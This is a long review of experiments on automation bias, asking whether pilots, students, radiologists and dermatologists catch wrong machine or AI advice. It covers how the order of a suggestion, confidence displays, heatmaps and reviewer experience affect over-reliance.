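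## Does seeing the machine's recommendation first spoil the check? Evidence from aviation

Independent evidence helps only if people use it. A shop manager with the accounts open next to the dashboard might read on the dashboard that sales were $130,000, find that plausible and never check the accounts. This may be partly because of the order in which people see the answer and the evidence. People who see the machine's answer first may have no rough answer of their own to compare it with, and may look at the evidence only to see whether it fits.

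Aviation researchers have studied this problem for over thirty years, because pilots get advice from computers and also have instruments they can check it against. The computers in their experiments were much simpler than today's AI, but the people using them were often experienced professionals.

### Three ways to plan a route around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots an interactive map for changing a flight's route after take-off. The map showed current storms, winds and turbulence, and a forecast of each for an hour ahead. Pilots could zoom in, display up to four routes, and compare the routes' fuel use and arrival times.

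Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- In the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking on the points it should pass through. The computer then worked out the best altitudes, the fuel left and the arrival time.
- In the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a suggested route at the start. This route avoided all the turbulence and rain in the forecast.

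All three versions were interactive and gave access to the same weather data, so they differed mainly in how much the computer proposed and when. Every pilot planned the same four flights in the same order.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the main test. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, and the computer suggested flying east, between two severe storms that could grow and merge. It chose this route because it treated the forecast as certain. A route further west was better. Pilots could see the storms on the map, and summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously unpredictable.

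The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, on the second and fourth flights, went the same way round the storm.

| Flight | Computer's suggestion | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Good | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Quicker, but closer to a moving storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

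In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. Of the ten pilots who saw the poor suggestion at the start, four accepted it and six rejected it. In the comparison group, one of ten accepted it. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

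The first flight provides stronger evidence that the suggestion changed how pilots thought. All 30 went north of the storm, but six of the sketchers stayed further from it than the computer's route did, and the difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.004). At one point, pilots could turn towards their destination or continue further north. The sketchers had to choose this part of the route themselves, so they zoomed in and saw that the shorter option passed close to the storm. This led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots in the other groups looked at the computer's route on a map of the whole country and concluded it was fine.

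Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake on that flight. But the same habit could lead a pilot to accept the poor route to San Antonio, where the forecast's uncertainty mattered much more.

The computer's suggestions also helped pilots. On the flight from Oakland, four sketchers went south, where the storm looked smaller. This took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel because of headwinds, which three of the sketchers had never checked. Only one of the 20 pilots with the other versions made this choice. Withholding suggestions to keep people alert can therefore lead to worse decisions, so it may be worthwhile only if the computer's bad suggestions are common or dangerous enough.

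### Checking the alternatives but not the suggestion

Even on the flight where some pilots accepted the poor route, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group plotted routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the request group (p < 0.022). Judged by their clicks alone, the automatic group would have seemed the most careful.

Several of them found the western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the computer's route because they had no other option in mind. They had looked for a fault in the western route but didn't seem to ask whether the forecast around the computer's route could be wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

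Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. It describes the result, but a designer needs to know where the pilot's reasoning went wrong. Telling these pilots to consider alternatives would not have helped, because they already had. They needed a reason to examine the suggestion as critically as they examined the alternative.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, extended the research to 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and monitor flights from the ground. From the results for pilots and dispatchers, they conclude that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation and how they weigh the alternatives. The pilots' records suggest that this happens even when people look at much the same information. On the San Antonio flight, all ten pilots in each group checked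 the storm map, but the groups seem to have been trying to find out different things from it.

The request version shows another way an interactive tool can mislead. If pilots ruled out all turbulence and rain, the computer routed them between the two severe storms, but if they allowed a little of each, it routed them west. The strictest setting, which sounds safest, produced the worse route because the computer did not account for possible movement of the storms. Filtering an AI's recommendations by "lowest risk" could cause the same problem if the AI's estimate of risk leaves something out.

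Doing the work oneself does not reliably prevent mistakes either. One participant who sketched his own route chose the poor eastern one without any suggestion from the machine, because he picked each leg separately and never compared the whole route with one to the west. Another drew a route around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than necessary.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the sketchers never saw a suggestion. Comparing them with the automatic group shows only the effect of having one. A better test would show everyone the same suggestion, either before or after they drew their own route. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give some evidence that order matters, since the harm from seeing a model's weights disappeared when people estimated each price first.

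Layton and colleagues propose that the computer instead show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warn that people might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one.

Newer planning software still starts from the computer's suggestions. Aerospace America describes Flyways, a program that proposes routes to dispatchers and learns from which ones they accept. It often finds routes they might not have considered, the same benefit seen in the Oakland flight. When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, Flyways prompts them for a reason. The answers could help improve the software, but if accepting a route requires no explanation, a busy dispatcher has a small incentive to accept.

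### Missing alerts and wrong instructions

The route planners could take time to explore, but the people in Skitka's report to NASA had to respond to a stream of events while doing something else. In one experiment, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when an aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and map were always right. They could therefore have avoided every error by checking instruments on the same screen.

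Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six.

But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, aided students were right 94% of the time, against 82% without it. The reported averages imply that on the other 12, they were right only 47% of the time, against 99% without it. At these rates, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy once it failed on about one event in five. It could do more harm than good well before that if the errors it caused were unusually serious.

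In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write that people without the aid outperformed those with it in a similar comparison. In the NASA report, people without the aid did better only on the events where the aid failed. Someone deciding whether to introduce such an aid needs both the overall result and the result for those events, because an average can hide a large drop in people's ability to catch the aid's errors.

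The students trusted the aid less than it deserved. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why lowering people's trust may not be enough to prevent these errors.

### Whether a colleague, a warning or accountability helps

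An airliner normally has two pilots, who should be able to catch each other's mistakes. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number.

This result is disappointing for anyone who relies on a second reviewer. If each partner had a 54% chance of accepting a wrong instruction, checked it independently and could veto it, both would accept it about 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). The student pairs accepted wrong instructions far more often, perhaps because each partner expected the other to be watching, or because both paid attention to the same announcement.

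The design may also have made the second person less useful. Only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped watch the screen and also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A colleague with nothing else to do might catch more errors. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots in a related NASA simulation, but they all flew in pairs, so that study can't show how much a second pilot helped.

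Showing some of the students the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid had no significant effect, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify the instructions. People probably stop noticing a reminder that appears every time, since it gives them no more reason to doubt a wrong instruction than a right one.

A different kind of training did help. Skitka told some students that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described the two kinds of error this causes, and explained how to avoid them. These students still followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, or 43% of them, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Both groups missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article on crews.

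It makes sense that the training reduced only one kind of error. An instruction on the screen gives people something to check. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing reminds them of their training, so they have to keep watching every gauge. Similarly, a warning may lead someone reading an AI's report to check a surprising claim, but it won't show them that the report left something out.

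Accountability seems to matter, but it is hard to impose. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied pilots trained on "glass cockpits", where screens replace many of the traditional dials. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. But pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had tried to make them feel it, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more conscientious, in which case asking others to sign a statement of responsibility wouldn't make them behave the same way.

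Accountability improved people's performance in other experiments, including work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that Wilkins cites in a thesis on accountability and automation. The difference may depend on what people are accountable for. Someone who has to justify how they checked an answer has a reason to look at the evidence, while someone responsible only for finishing on time may check less.

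### Describing the problem or prescribing the response

A computer can also help without recommending anything. It could tell a pilot that ice has formed on the tail and leave the pilot to decide what to do. Researchers call this a status display, as opposed to a command display, which tells the pilot which controls to move.

Icing is a good test because a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Ice on the wings can make them lose lift, and the pilot should then lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tail can push the nose down, and the pilot may need to pull back and raise the flaps. The response to either problem can make the other worse, and an aircraft coming in to land has little height in which to recover.

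In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which they encountered ice. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice better when the information was right, but pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid when it was wrong.

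Wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command and when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that in high-risk work, a status display may be better than one that gives commands, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

One explanation is that a pilot can follow a command without forming any view of what is wrong. With a status display, the pilot must work out a response, and while doing so may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the diagnosis would predict. The sketchers similarly noticed the uncertainty in the forecast when they had to choose the next part of the route.

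The status display still did harm when it was wrong. A statement that there is ice on the tail is the machine's conclusion, even though it recommends nothing. Removing recommendations from an AI dashboard might reduce overreliance, but a heading such as "Main cause: falling demand" can still mislead people. The size of the difference between the two displays is also uncertain, because each group had only nine pilots.

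The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had already recommended treating these two kinds of help separately. At level 1 of its ten-level scale for automating decisions, the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. The council advises using lower levels when the situation is uncertain and the consequences are risky. The report has a separate scale for automating information tasks, such as filtering data, comparing sensors and estimating how reliable a reading is.

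McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display of the last kind, again with pilots dealing with ice. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence in its current diagnosis. Pilots who saw this display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

Showing how confident an aid is in each diagnosis can help people decide which advice to doubt, as long as the aid tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time can't tell whether the current diagnosis is one of the bad ones.

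That condition would not have been met on the flight to San Antonio, where a confidence score based on the planning computer's own calculations would probably have been high. Showing pilots how far similar storms had strayed from their forecasts would have been more useful, because it would have given them evidence about the assumption that was wrong.

### Applying these results to AI review

People who review AI output usually see the answer first. They could avoid this by doing the whole task themselves, but they would then lose most of the time the AI was meant to save. Making a rough estimate first takes much less time. If the shop manager had written down that sales were probably about $100,000 before opening the dashboard, the manager would have been more likely to question a figure of $130,000.

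The first flight in Layton and colleagues' experiment suggests another option, which is to have the reviewer make one or two important decisions before seeing the result. For example, the software could ask the manager whether an order paid in two instalments should count once or twice. That would direct attention to the step where the error occurred. But these decisions are hard to choose, because the designer has to know where the AI is likely to go wrong. Layton and colleagues had predicted that suggestions could make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee this effect on the first flight, which they had designed themselves.

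People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the experiments probably underestimate the share that reviewers of a good AI system would miss. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the planning computer made a clearly poor suggestion on one flight in four. The National Research Council says air traffic controllers are weak at noticing unexpected, infrequent events.

Time pressure is a concern in only some of these studies. A pilot flying through ice may have only seconds to respond, while someone reviewing an AI's report can often put it aside and ask a colleague. But the route planners had time to explore, and two of the sketchers tried six routes each for the San Antonio flight before choosing one. Some pilots still chose badly, so extra time is not enough by itself. Skitka's students, who had to watch several things at once, are more like someone supervising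 a group of AI agents than someone reading a single report.

Pilots are also better trained for this kind of work than most people who review AI output. Those in Layton and colleagues' study had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience, and the more experienced pilots did not clearly perform better. All of them were experts, so expertise may still help, and novices might have done much worse. But the result suggests that a reviewer with twenty years in a profession may be no safer from a bad suggestion than one with ten.

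Aviation also offers unusually good independent evidence for checking a machine's advice. Fuel use follows known physical laws, and the students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were always right. Yet they often followed an aid that contradicted those gauges, and people in Borst and colleagues' air traffic study accepted a lot of bad advice with the radar on the same screen. A lawyer checking an AI's summary of a contract can compare it with the text, but has no instrument that reliably shows errors in the summary.

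Pilots also find out about some mistakes quickly. If a pilot responds to ice on the tail as if it were on the wings, the aircraft will soon handle worse, and the pilot may still have time to try the opposite response. A manager who orders extra stock because of an inflated sales figure on a dashboard may not discover the mistake for months, and may have used it for several more decisions by then.

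## Do visual aids help medical experts reject wrong AI readings?

A doctor who misreads a scan may not learn of the mistake for months or years. But a biopsy or later scans usually establish what the image showed, so researchers can have specialists read old images using different interfaces and count the errors. The image is also evidence independent of the AI, and it stays on the screen beside the AI's output.

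### Marks that stay hidden until a radiologist asks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image. On mammograms (breast X-rays), it traditionally shows all its marks after the radiologist has finished reading, as a check for anything overlooked. In two Dutch experiments, the radiologist instead clicked on a suspicious-looking spot, and the software showed whether it had marked that spot and how suspicious it had rated it. All other marks stayed hidden.

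Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) compared the two arrangements in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*. Nine certified screening radiologists and three residents read the mammograms of 200 women, 80 of whom had cancer, once with ordinary prompts and once with marks they had to query. In the session with prompts, they recorded their findings before and after the prompts appeared, so the researchers also had an unaided reading.

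The main measure was the partial area under the location ROC curve, which here amounts to the average share of cancers that readers located correctly while wrongly flagging no more than 20% of healthy cases. It was 0.57 for unaided reading and 0.62 with queried marks (p = 0.009), while prompts left it unchanged. Readers could not have achieved this improvement just by flagging more cases, because the measure compares them at the same false alarm rates.

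One likely reason is that readers saw fewer false marks. Health Imaging's *Asking for help* quotes the researchers' explanation that most radiologists queried only a few areas, so false marks did not interrupt them in unexpected places. Another likely reason is that a radiologist who clicks on a spot has already formed some opinion of it, unlike the pilots in Layton, Smith and McCoy's experiment who saw a suggested route before planning their own. If the software's score differs from that opinion, the radiologist has a reason to look again.

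However, the two displays differed in more than clicking. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, queried marks came with a suspicion score, whereas prompts were outlines without one. Prompts with scores might have worked just as well. The p-value also compares queried marks with unaided reading, not with prompts. The benefit varied a lot between readers. Health Imaging reports that it was small or absent among the more experienced ones, who did better without help.

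*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski et al., 2010) reports a similar pattern from an earlier experiment. Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms were given 120 cases. Forty of the cases had a cancer that the original screening had missed. Of the 587 software marks that readers could uncover, 546 were false. The table gives the average share of cancers that readers located while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of healthy cases.

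| Readers | Without CAD | With queried marks | Reader's and software's scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall improvement with queried marks was statistically significant (p = 0.012), and reading took about as long as before. But most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists got worse, falling from 30.2% to 25.7%. A weighted average of that radiologist's own scores and the software's would have reached 37.0%, so the software's scores contained useful information that the radiologist did not use. With so few readers, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it fits the later finding that experts gain less.

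Neither experiment can show whether querying helps with cancers that readers never notice, because readers query only the spots they have noticed. In Samulski and colleagues' study, readers on average neither queried nor reported 5 of the 41 correct marks (6.5 for the radiologists). The researchers point out that the software could show its most suspicious unqueried marks at the end, to check for oversights without first exposing readers to every false mark.

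Radiologists may also decide that a real cancer is harmless if they click on it and no mark appears. The overall scores include any such mistakes but don't show how common they were.

These results also come from software much weaker than current AI. Some researchers now studying AI for mammograms have returned to the question. They plan to compare showing the AI's information as soon as a case opens with showing it on request, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*.

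### Where radiologists look once an AI has marked the image

That team's first results are for marks visible during the reading. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms were of women with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). Total reading time did not change detectably.

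They also became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The chance that they would rate a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a healthy one rose from 93% to 97%. Looking less at unmarked areas is efficient as long as the AI has marked the right areas.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how experts respond when an AI misreads mammograms. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and scored them out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and put false marks on 14 others.

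On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers to 5 or 6. This omission effect was large even though the readers were experienced specialists who had the image in front of them and had found most of the same cancers before.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases with false marks when they used the AI, compared with 21% when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram received marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them, since radiologists may take a low-scoring mark as a sign of low suspicion even though the study counts it as a false positive.

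Readers therefore flagged fewer cases both among women with cancer and among women without it. That looks more like a shift in response bias than a loss of skill, although the two groups of images also differed in other ways. Because unnecessary recalls fell, a hospital that tracked only those would have considered the display a success.

The eye-tracking data offer a partial explanation. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes came to rest less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interprets this as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling radiologists to search the whole breast would not be enough.

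Every reader worked without the AI first and with it second, so the order may have affected the results, and the readers had little experience of working with AI. The share of AI errors was also far higher than in a clinic, and the AI's overall effect on detection depends on that share. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and leaving them unmarked lowers radiologists' detection of them by 32 percentage points. That lowers overall detection by 3.2 points, which the AI offsets if its marks raise detection of the other 90% by at least 3.6 points. In Taib and colleagues' test set, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, the marks would have needed to raise detection of the rest by 17 points.

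### Showing which part of the image the AI used

An AI can also show what its reading is based on, usually with a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. A heatmap could expose an error by highlighting the wrong place, as in Fok and Weld's lung cancer example.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether image explanations help clinicians reject wrong AI readings. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. The clinicians had each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged two cases alone and six with an AI. The researchers had deliberately biased the AI for three of those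 six cases. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations.

Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The reported changes from that baseline imply the following averages:

| What clinicians saw | Ordinary AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and image explanation | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased AI did much more harm than the ordinary one did good. The explanations reduced that harm by only an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have prevented more than half of it or none.

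This is disappointing because the explanations did reveal the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the explanation could have seen that the AI was using the wrong part of the X-ray. But many may not have known how to interpret it, or may have assumed that the AI had found something there that they couldn't see.

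Doctors can also supply their own explanation for why the AI highlighted an area. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens with skin lesions. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole and the dermatologist finds a sign of cancer there, they will assume the AI used that sign, when it might have used a surgical pen mark in the same area.

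*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two other kinds of visual explanation on chest X-rays: boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and a typical example of the disease shown beside the patient's X-ray. Each of the 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, judged eight cases, two of which came with wrong advice. Experts wrote the advice and drew the explanations to imitate a good AI.

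| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy with right advice | Physicians' accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Comparison with a typical X-ray | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was very low with both explanations, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with boxes, which Prinster and colleagues call "simple trust", or relying on advice without verifying it. Faster acceptance doesn't clearly show a lack of verification, since a box around a real patch of pneumonia also makes the advice quicker to verify. But physicians accepted advice faster with boxes whether or not it was correct.

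The physicians had to open the X-ray before they could see the advice, and could return to the X-ray afterwards. But they did not have to write down a diagnosis first, so many may have glanced at the image and waited for the AI's advice. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either picture was better than none.

Other experiments did include that comparison, with mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

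In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's result (p = 0.010). Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the balanced accuracies imply that explanations raised the share of healthy lungs correctly cleared from about 68% to 77%. The explanations seem to have helped radiologists reject false alarms, but not find lesions they would otherwise have missed.

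If the AI reports a lesion and highlights a rib, the radiologist can look at the rib and reject the finding. But if the AI misses a lesion, a highlight somewhere else gives the radiologist no reason to look where the lesion is.

Highlights are also less useful when a diagnosis depends on combining several findings. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) studied how radiologists used explanations when an AI assessed how far a cancer had spread. One kind of explanation let them verify individual lesions, but not how the AI combined them into a stage. Another kind followed clinical reasoning more closely. Radiologists trusted it most and found it transparent, but demanding to use.

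### An experiment in which heatmaps halved the errors

The best result for heatmaps comes from a study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a heatmap. The AI used categories like those of BI-RADS, radiologists' standard scale for rating how suspicious a mammogram is. The researchers secretly moved 30% of its recommendations up or down by one category.

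When the radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making a decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. When they saw it after their first reading, they abandoned a correct decision for the wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases without a heatmap and 17.2% with one. So bad advice could still mislead them after they had formed an opinion. The before and after rates measure slightly different mistakes, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the order mattered.

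The drop is large, but the heatmaps may not have caused all of it. The radiologists always used them last, when they were seeing the mammograms for the third time, and by then they may have remembered some cases or become more sceptical of the AI. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following advice shown first also fell by less, 44% compared with about 62% based on the counts alone.

The way the researchers made the errors may also have helped radiologists catch them. They changed the recommendation, but the heatmap seems to have come from the AI's original analysis. If so, a radiologist might see a worrying category beside a heatmap that showed nothing of concern, and the mismatch would expose the error. When an AI misreads an image on its own, the recommendation and the heatmap come from the same mistaken analysis and may well agree. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study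 faced such errors, and the explanations they saw helped much less.

Despite these results, Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the AI looked but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Pesapane advises radiologists to treat the heatmap as a prompt to look again.

### Dermatologists who became surer but hardly more accurate

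Chanda and colleagues tried to fix the problem of unexplained highlights. Their AI looks for features that dermatologists already use to recognize melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One example is black dots near the edge of a mole. If the AI finds at least two of these features, it diagnoses melanoma, names the features and outlines where it found them. A dermatologist can then check whether the features are there.

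In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles. They worked first without AI, then with its diagnosis alone, and finally with the diagnosis and explanation. The results for the last two stages were:

| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

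When clinicians saw explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%, both highly significant increases. Their accuracy and their agreement with wrong diagnoses also rose, but not significantly (p = 0.34 and p = 0.126). Most of the practical benefit came from the AI's diagnosis alone, which had already raised accuracy from 66.2% before clinicians saw any explanation.

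Of the results in these medical studies, this one comes closest to the false confidence that Interface C produced in the worked example. But clinicians saw the same images again in the last stage, and familiarity alone could have made them more confident. The average also includes both right and wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't show how much more confident they became in the wrong ones.

Explanations may still improve accuracy, since the p-value implies that the true effect could have been anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 3. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, found a significant gain of 2.8 points. Explanations in a specialist's own terms probably help a little, but the gain in accuracy looks small compared with the increase in confidence.

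Chanda and colleagues' display also showed when the AI was uncertain, but clinicians trusted uncertain and certain predictions equally, with average ratings of 6.96 and 6.95. Pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment made better use of such information, but their display updated continuously, and they could feel the aircraft respond.

Experience made some difference, although the overall correlation was weak. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about examining skin lesions gained more from the explanations. Those who rarely did such examinations performed best with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the researchers added explanations. This fits Larkin and Simon's point that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it.

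### How far experience protects against bad advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

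| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a department that had seen only correct suggestions could not tell from the results which radiologists were checking them. When the suggestions were incorrect, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more than half of the time.

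Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these the radiologists would have read correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a system they know. The BI-RADS scale may also exaggerate the danger, because some neighbouring categories lead to much the same care.

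Experience may protect better against false alarms than against omissions. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the two more experienced groups to follow suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a similar difference for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI marked normal vessels, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers saw nothing unusual fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 such readings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

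Taib and colleagues' readers were also not misled by the false marks, but they missed many more cancers when the AI left them unmarked. An expert can check a marked vessel and see that it is normal, but has no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. Similarly, Skitka's training helped students question wrong instructions but did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

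A doctor can also read an image correctly but manage the patient wrongly because of bad AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave radiology residents wrong risk estimates for breast images. The residents changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right BI-RADS category. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A study that recorded only their categories would have missed much of the harm.

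The form of a written explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes work by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists made the best diagnoses when a language model explained its advice step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors routinely write. This familiar format may have made the advice look like a colleague's.

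### What a successful screening trial leaves open

A Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, is strong evidence that AI can still help doctors. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers when radiologists had AI support, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without it, and AI support did not increase false alarms.

The trial does not isolate the effect of the interface, however. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes between using AI to replace one of two radiologists, to sort mammograms by risk, and to advise radiologists as they read. The Swedish system combined the last two by determining whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and by marking suspicious areas. The extra detections could have come from the marks, from the additional attention given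 to the riskiest mammograms, or from radiologists being more willing to flag a case they knew was in the high-risk group. Every radiologist with AI support also had the same kind of display, so the trial did not compare designs.

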